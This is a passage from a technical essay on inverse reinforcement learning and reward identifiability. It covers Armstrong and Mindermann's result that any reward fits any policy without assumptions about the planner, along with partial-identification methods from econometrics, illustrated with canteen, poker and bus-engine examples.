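The assumption of a unique best fit matters even more for sets of rewards. Under Boltzmann rationality, adding a point to the reward of every dish does not change any probability, so the log-probabilities are flat in that direction, which violates strong log-concavity. Reward shaping has the same effect in larger problems. The guarantee can apply only if another assumption removes this ambiguity, which feasible reward sets are meant to preserve. The problem did not arise in the grid and Lunar Lander experiments because the unknown reward was always a single number.

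Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They treat ambiguity as a separate issue and suggest that future work use better measures of reward similarity. They also warn that someone who relies on their guarantee when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

The two analyses also suit different purposes. Averaging over likely data is reasonable for someone who needs a good estimate for a familiar kind of problem. A feasible reward set is supposed to contain every reward function that could be true, and its users may plan for the worst one. A few reward functions with very large errors are therefore a more serious problem for them, even if most demonstrators have ordinary reward functions.

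### Getting the kind of mistake roughly right

If no model of people can be perfect, it matters whether a rough model of their actual mistakes is better than a standard one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with eight kinds of departure from optimal choice, including random errors, short-sightedness, over-optimism, an exaggerated belief in their control over events, and a stronger reaction to losses than to gains.

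One study found that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. The observer in the study assigns a probability to each possible reward function, then updates these probabilities after watching the person. With the wrong model, the true reward function could end up less probable than it was at the start. Similarly, a set of compatible rewards built on a wrong model can exclude the true reward function entirely.

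A rough model of the right kind of mistake did better than a model of noisy rationality. For example, modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted helped even when the exact degree was unknown.

Chan and colleagues also found that mistakes can make behaviour more informative if the observer models them correctly. In their example, a rational driver merges into traffic in the same way whether or not they like high speeds. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they do not, so the observer can infer the preference. In randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. The exception was the uneven reaction to gains and losses.

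The benefit of a rough model seems to conflict with the proof that any error in the discount factor can be serious, but the results probably differ because they allow different sets of rewards. In the random environments, only three of the ten states gave any reward, and each had four possible values, so the observer chose from just 64 reward functions. These always included the true one but excluded most of those that shaping could produce.

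An observer of real people has no such list, and checking the results is also harder. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because researchers do not know real people's true reward functions. To infer those functions from what people do or report, researchers would first have to decide which irrationalities affect those actions and reports.

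## Joining the sets of every possible model leaves no constraint

An observer who doubts every particular behavioural model could refuse to choose one. The observer would list the models that might be right, work out the feasible reward set for each, and join the sets together. For a family F of behavioural models and an observed policy π, the union set is

{ R : f(R) = π for at least one f in F }.

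If the demonstrator's own model is in the family, the demonstrator's true reward function is in the union set. The observer doesn't need to know which model is right, or even how probable each one is.

In the canteen, exact optimality allows only reward functions of the form (v, v, v), and Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 allows only (v, v − 0.69, v − 1.79). An observer who keeps both sets retains the true reward function if either model is correct. Adding a third model can only enlarge this union, unlike adding a demonstrator, which can only shrink a joint feasible set. A cautious observer therefore has a reason to keep adding models, and the most cautious choice is to include every possible model.

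### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann study this largest family. Their planners are arbitrary functions from reward functions to policies and need not be rational in any sense. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π. (They state the theorem for policies without randomness, but the same proof works for random ones.)

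The union set over all planners therefore contains every reward function. In the canteen, the planner in the proof describes someone who takes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, whatever they like to eat. So an observer who knows the policy exactly has the same set of candidate rewards as someone who has never visited the canteen.

The observer learns almost as little about the planner from behaviour. They can rule out only planners that never produce the observed policy, such as one under which everybody always takes the same dish.

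Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we can't conclude what ought to be from facts about what is without a further premise. Here, the person's behaviour is the fact, the reward function is the conclusion, and an assumption about the planner is the missing premise. They also cite a proof that, without such a premise, any policy an assistant follows could be at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

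### Why more environments do not help

Ordinary reward ambiguity often shrinks when the observer sees the same person in new situations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of someone in a maze who always takes a shortest path to square x. The observer can't tell whether another square, y, is also worth something. But if new walls leave x far away and y close, and the person goes to y, then y has some value, and the distances limit how much more x can be worth.

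Amin and Singh assume that the person behaves optimally in every environment. The true reward function is then in every environment's feasible set, so the observer can discard any reward function that is missing from one of them. If the observer can design the environments freely, very few are needed:

- The first environments offer choices between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
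- The later ones offer a choice between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent, which gives the value of that state.

With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, on a scale where the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The only exception is a person who values all states equally, because such a person may do anything.

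Under maximum causal entropy, two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by counting equations. The second policy gives one equation for each state and action, linking the state values in the two environments. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 equations for 200 unknown values. If the equations have no solution, the observer learns that one of the assumptions is wrong.

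Both methods keep the planner fixed while the environment changes. If the planner is unknown, the observer has to repeat the exercise for every candidate planner and join the results. Let p(R, E) be the policy that planner p produces in environment E. After the observer has seen policies π₁, …, πₙ in environments E₁, …, Eₙ, the union set is

{ R : some planner p gives p(R, Eᵢ) = πᵢ for every i }.

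One possible planner returns π₁ in E₁, π₂ in E₂ and so on, whatever the reward function is. Under this planner, every reward function is compatible with those policies, so the union set still contains every reward function, however many environments the observer has seen.

Suppose the cook swaps A and C, so that C is nearest the till, and the person starts taking C 60% of the time. The observer has learned that position matters. But the person may dislike walking, in which case position belongs in the reward function, or may give in to whatever is nearest, in which case it belongs in the planner. Further rearrangements would improve the observer's predictions without settling which explanation is right.

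### Wanting and avoiding look the same

A much smaller family can also prevent the observer from learning what the person prefers. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Someone with planner −p behaves as someone with planner p would if all their likes and dislikes were swapped. If p always picks the best action, −p always picks the worst.

Now suppose that a family contains the negative of each of its planners, and that R is in the union set because p(R) = π for some p in the family. Then

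(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so −R is in the union set too. Replacing R with −R changes the sign of every expected return, so any policy that was better than another is now worse. The observer therefore cannot conclude that any policy is strictly better than any other.

Suppose the family in the canteen example has just two members, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and its negative. The union set contains the reward functions (v, v − 0.69, v − 1.79) and (v, v + 0.69, v + 1.79). The observer still learns that B is in the middle and how the gaps on either side of it compare in size. But either A or C may be the favourite, so the cook does not know which of them to drop.

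Hardly anyone consistently seeks out what they like least, as −p would require, but opposite wants can also lead to the same behaviour in people who plan sensibly. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that he has the cards. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but she acts rationally on her beliefs in both.

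Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, if Alice is human, we could usually find out what she wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. They argue this works because we already assume a great deal about how people behave. They also suggest looking at the algorithm behind her decision, which would use her own cards in one case and Bob's manner in the other. The algorithm is evidence beyond behaviour, and it helps only if we know what its parts, or the parts of Alice's brain, represent.

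### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. An observer could likewise give more weight to simple combinations of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

They describe three pairs that fit any policy without randomness. For a delivery driver who always takes the same turn at each junction, they are:

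- a planner that always returns the driver's actual policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to each turn the driver takes and 0 to all others;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

According to the first pair, the driver wants nothing. According to the second, the driver wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. In a talk on the subject, Armstrong gives full rationality as a typical simple explanation of human behaviour, under which every decision in our lives was the best we could have made. According to the third pair, the driver gets every decision wrong. (For someone who chooses randomly, the log-policy reward plays the same role as the reward function in the second pair.)

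All three pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A program that produces a compatible planner and reward function needs only one more step, applying the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Conversely, a program that produces the policy needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of the three pairs. If K stands for complexity, then

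K(any of the three pairs) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + a little more.

So the true pair (p, R) cannot be much simpler than these three. It also cannot be much simpler than its reversal, (−p, −R), which only adds a couple of minus signs.

Explanations are commonly weighted by simplicity, with the weight halved for each extra bit of program length. If the reversed pair takes five more bits than the true one, the true pair gets 32 times as much weight. More observations can never change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The odds also depend on the programming language, and in another language the reversed pair might get more weight.

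The argument depends on the choice of language. The complexities of an object in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for languages in which the necessary operations add at most c to the length of a program. Their proofs are rigorous once we fix the language and c. They call the general claims semi-formal because it takes judgement to decide whether a language is reasonable and whether c is small enough.

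They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the three degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any account contains judgements that behaviour alone does not settle. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour, despite a long search.

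These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people really do act by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the conjecture would be false. Even so, the true pair, the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair would be nearly tied in simplicity. Because all these pairs make the same predictions, the near tie matters much more to someone who wants the reward function itself than to someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

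Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one that also counts running time, but the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still allow combinations of them, such as one that uses the first pair in some states and the second in the rest.

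### Some assumption, but not necessarily a strong one

A good reply to the theorem is that nobody finds every planner equally credible. The planner in the proof has the figures 60, 30 and 10% built into it, so they would stay the same even if dish A made the person ill. We can reject this planner without claiming to know much about human psychology. The theorem shows only that an observer needs some assumption about the planner, not that the observer needs Boltzmann rationality or another complete formula.

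Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption because it leaves out bias, and they consider simplicity too weak. They hope to infer the rest from data after making a few assumptions, which they call normative, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. If behaviour alone cannot support these judgements, people must already share some such assumptions.

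Instead of writing the assumptions down, the observer can learn the behavioural model from examples in which the reward function is already known, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. A learned model could capture biases that no standard formula describes. But the observer has to assume that the new demonstrator turns wants into actions the same way the people in the examples did, and somebody has to establish what those people wanted.

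### Attention and habit can hide any reward

Dismissing planners that ignore the reward is not enough to make the union set informative. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows this for a family of models in which people respond to rewards in a fairly ordinary way. The setting is one in which people compare two options, such as two answers from a language model, and say which is better. The usual method treats the logarithm of the odds as the difference in reward, which is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Xing's model is

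ln(odds of choosing i over j) = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where βᵢⱼ ≥ 0 measures how much attention people give to the difference in reward. The default, ηᵢⱼ, is a tendency to choose one of the options for other reasons, such as its format or the order in which people see the two. If people split almost evenly, the options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice.

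As long as βᵢⱼ is positive, improving an option makes people choose it more often. Even so, Xing proves that any reward function fits any set of comparisons. Pick a reward function R and any values for attention, and set each default to

ηᵢⱼ = (observed log-odds) − βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

Substituting this into the model cancels the reward terms and leaves the observed log-odds.

Suppose the canteen offers two dishes at a time, and the person chooses A over B by 2 to 1, B over C by 3 to 1 and A over C by 6 to 1. A reward function that gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 makes C the favourite. It fits these choices with β = 1 for every pair if the defaults are 1.19 for A over B, 1.60 for B over C and 2.79 for A over C. Under this model, the person would respond normally to a better recipe for C but still has a strong habit of taking A.

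More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because they only make the estimate of each total, ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), more precise. Even without defaults, the observer cannot separate attention from reward. A reward gap of 2 points with β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5 points with β = 2 both lead people to choose the better option about 73% of the time.

To learn about the rewards, the observer has to restrict the defaults, and perhaps attention as well. The table shows what the observer can learn under different restrictions when the comparisons connect all the options.

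| Assumption | What the comparisons determine about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Any defaults, any attention | Nothing |
| No defaults, attention may differ between pairs | Which option is better in each pair without an even split |
| No defaults, equal attention | All rewards, up to scale and an added constant |
| Equal attention, and each option has its own fixed appeal | Only a mixture of reward and appeal |

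In the second row, a set of rewards has an advantage over a single best fit. In an example from Xing, the true rewards for three options are 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and people pay most attention when comparing the second option with the third. They choose the first over the second 60% of the time, the first over the third 60% of the time, and the second over the third 88% of the time. Each majority favors the option with the higher reward, but the usual method ranks the second option above the first because the 88% majority over the third raises the second option's score. An observer who keeps every reward function that agrees with the direction of each majority, and ignores the majority's size, gets the ranking right.

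The assumption in the third row is partly testable. If it holds, the log-odds of the first option over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must add up to zero. In the example they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing ran a test of this kind on 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. The departures from the rule were small but larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could have caused them, but so could pooling votes from different people on different questions. Passing the test would not have proved the assumption either, because choices that depend on both reward and a fixed liking for, say, familiar formats would also pass.

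Other evidence, such as response times, can help separate attention from reward. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the bars' distances from the target in every trial. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this gap, but response time carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. To apply this to dishes or written answers, the observer would have to assume that people also choose faster there when the gap in reward is larger.

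Intervening can also help if the observer already knows what kind of bias to look for. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users of an AI system who update their beliefs correctly, but on experiences that a cognitive bias has distorted. Watching these users is not enough to identify the bias, but a series of interventions with zero reward makes it identifiable if the distortion depends on what the user already believes, as in confirmation bias. This guarantee does not cover every fixed distortion, so the observer must still assume what form the bias takes before the intervention can measure it.

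## Joining the sets of a restricted family of models

An observer can choose among many families of models that are broader than one exact formula for people's mistakes but exclude planners that ignore the reward. A family's members may differ in almost every detail but share some modest property, such as taking the best option most often. The union set of such a family can still exclude many reward functions.

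### A reward survives unless every model excludes it

Suppose the family G contains every model in the family F. If a reward function R is in the union set of F, then f(R) = π for some model f in F. Since f is also in G, R is in the union set of G. Enlarging a family can therefore add reward functions to its union set but never remove any.

The union set excludes a reward function R only if f(R) ≠ π for every model f in the family, so a single model with f(R) = π keeps R in the set.

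A claim about the reward therefore holds throughout the union set exactly when it holds throughout each model's feasible set. In the canteen, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 implies that A is 0.69 points better than B, while β = 2 implies a gap of 0.35. An observer who allows both values can't say how large the gap is, but can still say that A is better, because both models imply it. We can therefore find claims that hold for a whole family by identifying a property that all its models share and working out what that property and the observed policy imply about the reward.

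Economists have worked this way for decades. They use the term "identified set" for all the parameter values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a research programme that Charles Manski started in 1989. The researcher begins with the data and almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the set. The set may eventually shrink to a single value, but the aim is to show how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. We can do this in reverse in the canteen, starting from a strong assumption and weakening it.

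### Weakening the assumption step by step

Suppose first that the person is Boltzmann-rational, but the observer knows only that β is positive. Then

R(A) − R(B) = (ln 2)/β and R(B) − R(C) = (ln 3)/β.

The union set fixes the order of the dishes and the ratio of the gaps between them, but not the size of the gaps. A is best, C is worst, and the gap between A and B is 0.63 times the gap between B and C. If we give the best dish a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0, every member of the set becomes (1, 0.61, 0). All members therefore rank all policies the same way. For example, choosing B every day ranks above tossing a coin between A and C under every member, because 0.61 is more than 0.5.

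A larger family contains every model that gives better options higher probabilities and equally good options equal ones. With this family, the observed policy implies only that R(A) > R(B) > R(C). One model in the family always gives the best of three options 60%, the next 30% and the worst 10%, with tied options sharing their probabilities equally. Under this model, every reward function with that order produces the observed policy, so the union set contains them all. B may now be worth 0.99 or 0.01, and the set doesn't determine whether B is better than the coin toss.

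The next family requires only that the best options be the most likely choices. It includes someone who usually picks the best dish but otherwise takes whatever is closest. A must still be best, but B and C can rank in either order.

Finally, the observer can add the negative of each of these models, under which people most often take what they like least. The set then contains the reversal of each of its reward functions, so A may be the best dish or the worst. The set excludes only reward functions that rank A between other dishes or tie it with another dish.

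Three dishes have six possible rankings without ties. The table shows how many remain possible at each step. The last column gives the true rewards of the four people from the earlier comparison of wrong models, who all choose A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Each person's rewards appear in the first row where the set includes them.

| Family of models | What the choices establish | Rankings left | True rewards that enter |
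|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, any β > 0 | Order A, B, C and the ratio of the gaps | 1 | (0.90, 0.55, 0), Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 |
| Better options are more likely | Order A, B, C | 1 | (1, 0.5, 0), another pattern of slips |
| Best options are the most likely | A is best | 2 | (1, 0, 0.5), takes B out of habit |
| The same, plus their negatives | A is best or worst | 4 | (0, 0.5, 1), gives in to A |
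| All planners | Nothing | 6 | Any others |

The true rewards of the person who gives in to A are in the set by luck. The person takes A because it is nearest the till, whereas the reversed models describe someone who seeks out the worst dish. Both behaviors lead to A here because the nearest dish is also the one this person likes least. If this person liked A better than B, their true rewards would be missing from the set. A union set can therefore contain the true reward function even if the family does not contain the true model, but the observer has no reason to count on it.

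### Combining two weak assumptions

A declared limit ε on the demonstrator's loss also defines a family, which contains every model under which the loss never exceeds ε, whatever the reward function. The feasible set for the limit is the union set of this family.

This family does not fit anywhere in the sequence above. With a limit of 0.29 and the same scale from 0 to 1, the set includes (0.99, 1, 0), which makes B the best dish, but excludes (1, 0, 0.5), because the person loses 0.35 under it. The family in which the best options are the most likely excludes the first reward and includes the second.

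An observer who believes both assumptions can keep only the models that satisfy both. The limit implies that C is the worst dish and the other assumption implies that A is the best, so together they establish the whole order, which neither does alone. They also set a lower bound on the value of B. With R(A) = 1 and R(C) = 0, the person's loss is 0.4 − 0.3R(B), which is at most 0.29 only if R(B) is at least 0.37.

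Neither assumption specifies a formula for mistakes, and the result is nearly as informative as the one from Boltzmann rationality with an unknown β. But the observer still has to justify both assumptions, and the person who takes B out of habit satisfies only one of them.

### When the best actions are the most frequent ones

The assumption that the best options are the most likely also works for sequences of choices. The result below is derived from a class of models that Skalse and Abate define, but they do not state it as a theorem.

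A model f belongs to the class if, for every reward function R, the policy f(R) takes every action with positive probability and the most likely actions in each state are exactly those with the highest value. Boltzmann rationality belongs to the class for every β, but exact optimality and maximum causal entropy do not. Assuming Boltzmann rationality still gives the right optimal policies if the true model is in this class.

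If the observed policy π takes every action with positive probability, the union set of the whole class contains exactly the reward functions for which the best actions in every state are the ones π takes most often.

The proof has two halves:

- Suppose R is in the union set. Then f(R) = π for some f in the class. By the definition of the class, the most likely actions under π are the best actions under R.
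- Suppose that the best actions under R are the most frequent ones under π. Build a model that returns π for R and the Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1 for every other reward function. This model satisfies the definition everywhere, so it belongs to the class. It turns R into π, so R is in the union set.

We can also write these reward functions down, using the same steps as for exact optimality:

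r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where ζ(s, a) is zero for the most frequent actions in state s and greater than zero for all others. V can be any function of the state.

The resulting set is almost the same as the one exact optimality would give if the demonstrator always took their most frequent action in each state. The only difference is that the penalties must be strictly positive. Unlike under exact optimality, a driver's occasional wrong turns do not affect the set, because they do not change which turn is the most frequent.

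In return, the observer gives up all the information in the other percentages, so an action taken 39% of the time may be far worse than one taken 1% of the time. As under exact optimality, the reward functions in the set can rank suboptimal policies differently. The set is also sensitive to small changes in behaviour when two actions are almost equally frequent, because such a change can reverse which one is more frequent.

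Adding the model of an exactly optimal demonstrator to the family would weaken the conclusion slightly. Because the demonstrator takes every action, that model contributes reward functions that make all policies equally good. The observer could then conclude only that no action is better than the most frequent one.

A bigger problem is that the values in the definition depend on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, which have so far been the same for every model in the family. In the earlier detour example, the true rewards for going straight and for the two legs of the detour were (1, −180, 200). An observer who allows discount factors of both 0.90 and 0.91 keeps this reward function because it makes the detour better at 0.91. The observer also keeps (1, 182, −200) because it makes the detour better at 0.90. But at either discount factor, the detour is better under one of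 these reward functions and going straight is better under the other.

The remaining conclusion is that the person's own reward function, paired with the person's own discount factor, makes the detour better. An observer who lists the reward functions without their corresponding models loses this information.

### Leaving the economist's shocks unspecified

Economists who explain varied behaviour by hidden shocks face the same choice of family, because each shock distribution gives a different behavioural model. The standard Gumbel distribution is only one option. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) calls assuming the wrong distribution an important issue, because it affects conclusions about how firms would respond to changes.

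Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, study what can still be inferred from repeated choices between two options when the distribution of the shocks is unknown. They assume that the shocks average zero and have the same distribution in every observed state, but otherwise allow the distribution to have almost any shape. Their identified set is the union set of this family.

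Under these assumptions, we can learn very little from one choice situation. Suppose a person takes the bus on 60% of days, when it is 1 point better than walking, and walks on the other 40%, when walking is 4 points better. On average, walking is better by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point. So the option a person chooses more often can have the lower average reward, even if they make the best choice every day. Assuming that the best option is the most frequent one would exclude this person's true reward function.

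Comparing several situations is more informative because the shock distribution is the same in all of them. If the person takes the bus more often in the rain, then the bus must have a larger average advantage in the rain. (For someone who plans ahead, the advantage includes future consequences.) This conclusion holds for every distribution in the family, so it also holds throughout the union. It would not follow if the distribution could differ between situations. Norets and Tang consider the restrictions that remain in that case too weak to be useful in empirical work.

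An observer can't test infinitely many possible distributions one by one, but Norets and Tang show that the distribution matters only through two numbers for each state. The first, δ, is the threshold at which a shock is just large enough to change the person's choice. The second, e, is the average shock when all shocks below that threshold are counted as zero.

To check whether some distribution could produce a given list of these numbers, put the states in order, from the highest probability of choosing the option, p₁, to the lowest. For each pair of neighbouring states, the numbers must satisfy

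δᵢ > (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)/(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) > δᵢ₊₁.

The fraction in the middle is the average size of the shocks that fall between the two thresholds, so it must lie between them. Similar conditions apply above the highest threshold and below the lowest. If all these conditions hold, a suitable distribution exists.

These conditions are linear in δ and e. The equations that connect the thresholds to the rewards are also linear once the discount factor is fixed. Solving a linear programme therefore shows whether a proposed reward function fits the choices under at least one shock distribution. In Norets and Tang's application, solving one took about a second on an ordinary computer.

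### What happened to the bus engines

Norets and Tang applied the method to Rust's study of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals, and the cost of keeping an engine rises linearly with mileage. To compare the results with a known truth, they computed the manager's choice probabilities from a model with Gumbel shocks.

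Without the assumption about the shocks, the identified set included values five times as large as the true ones. Without both that assumption and the assumption that costs rise linearly, it included values more than a thousand times as large. The scale of the shocks was fixed in both cases, so these figures don't merely reflect a change of units.

The extreme values come from rare choices. The manager has around a one-in-10,000 chance of replacing a nearly new engine. To infer how unattractive this replacement normally is, the economist has to know how large a one-in-10,000 shock is. The shock may be fairly modest if the distribution has thin tails, but it can be enormous if the distribution has a long tail, even though the observed frequency of replacement is the same.

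Norets and Tang then restricted the family further by allowing the thresholds to differ from those of the standard model by only roughly one standard deviation, and then by only a quarter of that. The identified sets shrank considerably, and each lay inside the one before, as follows from the rule for unions. This method is useful for relaxing a formula gradually when a researcher thinks it is approximately right but has no reason to believe it is exact.

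They found the same sensitivity in Rust's original records. When they assumed nothing about the shape of the shocks, the range of costs compatible with the data was far wider than Rust's standard errors suggested. They conclude that such assumptions "can have an enormous effect on parameter estimates". Predictions of behaviour under new conditions changed much less for most mileages.

*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2022) extends this approach to choices between more than two options. It replaces the single Gumbel distribution with a weighted mixture of several, and lets the data influence how many to use. For any shock distribution, some finite mixture produces the same choice probabilities, so restricting the family to mixtures loses no generality. The results for the bus engines agree with the earlier ones. In a model of how people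 use medical care and miss work, relaxing the standard assumption also made the conclusions more uncertain.

Another option is to leave the shock distribution unspecified but restrict the rewards more tightly. *Dynamic discrete choice* models normally do the reverse, following Magnac and Thesmar's result that rewards of unrestricted form are identifiable only if the economist fully specifies the shock distribution. *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) instead gives the rewards a formula with a few unknown parameters, so it can estimate them without specifying the shock distribution. This helps when the economist has a better theory of costs than of shocks. Someone inferring what people want will seldom be in that position, since they usually hope to learn the form of the reward.

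### Bounding a person's patience

Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance, often between 0.9 and 0.99. Norets and Tang also treated it as unknown. With unrestricted shocks, every discount factor they tried between 0 and 1 was compatible with the choices for some costs. As in the detour example, the pairs of discount factors and costs were still informative, because different discount factors required different costs. When they kept the shocks close to the standard model, no discount factor below 0.52 was compatible with the choices for any costs of the assumed form.

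In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) get such bounds from general expectations about rewards, such as that a farmer's payoff from a crop should not fall when the crop becomes more profitable on the market. They keep the shock distribution fixed and ask which discount factors are compatible with these expectations.

A version of the detour example shows why this can work. Suppose the observer knows that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, that going straight is worth 1 point, and that the first leg of the detour has a reward of −180. From the person's choices, the observer infers that the detour is better by 1 point. The second leg must then contribute 182 points after discounting. If its reward can't exceed 200, the discount factor must be at least 182/200 = 0.91. Without that limit, the person could be much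 less patient.

In the general method, a candidate discount factor, the observed choices and enough restrictions together determine the rewards. The researcher then checks whether those rewards satisfy the remaining restrictions. Equality restrictions lead to polynomial equations in the discount factor, which usually leave only a few possible values, while inequality restrictions lead to ranges.

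Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. They allowed for several types of field with different patterns of crop rotation. On one type, farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. If the payoff rises with market profitability, the discount factor for this type lies between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the values economists usually assume.

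This is a substantial result for such a mild assumption about payoffs, but it also depends on the assumed shock distribution. If that distribution were unknown too, the observer would have to join the ranges from all the candidate distributions, and the combined range could be much wider.

### Not knowing what the person knew

A behavioural model also includes what the person knows. Someone who takes an umbrella on a dry day may have seen a rain forecast. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) study an analyst who assumes a person updates beliefs correctly and maximises expected reward, but knows nothing about what the person learned or when.

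In one of their examples, a firm must bet on technology X or technology Y. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can wait before choosing, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ (unrelated to the thresholds above). The analyst sees the firm wait and wants to know how patient it must be.

The firm can earn at most 5δ by waiting, but it can earn 4 on average by tossing a coin and betting at once, whatever the truth about the technologies. Waiting is therefore a mistake if δ is below 4/5, no matter what the firm knew or expected to learn. If δ is at least 4/5, waiting makes sense for a firm that thinks X and Y equally likely and expects to learn the answer soon. So the choice to wait shows only that δ ≥ 4/5.

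The analyst still has a useful bound after joining the sets from every possible history of information, because every model in the family assumes that the firm would have tossed the coin if that were better. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that this kind of argument always works. If no information could justify a sequence of choices, then a single alternative plan would have been better whatever the person knew.

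Data on many firms can tighten the bound. If a share w of similar firms wait and then bet on X, the bound becomes

δ ≥ 2/(3 − w)

whenever w is more than one half. For w = 0.75, this gives δ ≥ 0.89. If most firms that wait end up choosing X, then X was probably a good bet from the start, so they gained less from waiting and must have been more patient.

The analyst needs to know the payoffs of 5 and 3, so this example has little bearing on a person whose wants are completely unknown. But it shows that the set can still be informative when one part of the behavioural model is unknown, provided that the other parts are well established.

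### When the data can reject a family

An empty union set proves that the true model is not in the family, as long as the observer knows the policy exactly and has not wrongly restricted the rewards. With a finite sample, chance alone can make the estimated set empty, so the observer needs a statistical test.

de Oliveira and Lamba give an example of such a rejection. Companies can invest 1 unit in a project and then either invest another unit or pull back. A company that never invests gets 0, and one that pulls back loses 1. One that invests twice gains 2 if conditions are good and loses 2 if they are bad. Pulling back looks foolish afterwards, but a company may have had good news at first and bad news later.

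This explanation can't hold if nearly all companies pull back. If a share q of them do, they lose q in total, and the others gain at most 2(1 − q). Rational companies would not invest if they would do better on average by never investing, so 2(1 − q) must be at least q. If more than two-thirds of the companies pull back, they can't all be rational, whatever information they have.

The argument assumes that the companies receive separate news. If they all rely on the same public report, they might all invest after a good report and pull back after a bad one. An analyst who sees 80% of companies pull back may therefore conclude that they are irrational, when only the assumption of separate news is wrong. An empty set shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

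The families in the canteen example are much harder to reject. The smallest, the Boltzmann family, fits any percentages if the person takes each dish at least some of the time. The larger families contain it, so they fit those percentages too.

The exact identified set is often hard to compute, so researchers may report a larger set that contains it and therefore doesn't wrongly exclude any values. Molinari warns that this larger set may contain values even when the exact set is empty, so researchers may fail to notice that their assumptions are wrong.

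### What several environments can add

Observing a person in several environments can narrow the union set, but only if the observer assumes that something about the person's behavioural model stays the same.

Suppose the canteen also offers A and a new dish, D, on a separate menu, and the same person takes D 60% of the time. The table shows what the observer learns from the two menus together.

| Assumption | What the choices establish about D |
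|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with the same β on both menus | D is better than A, by 58% of the gap between A and B |
| Boltzmann, but β may differ between menus | D is better than A |
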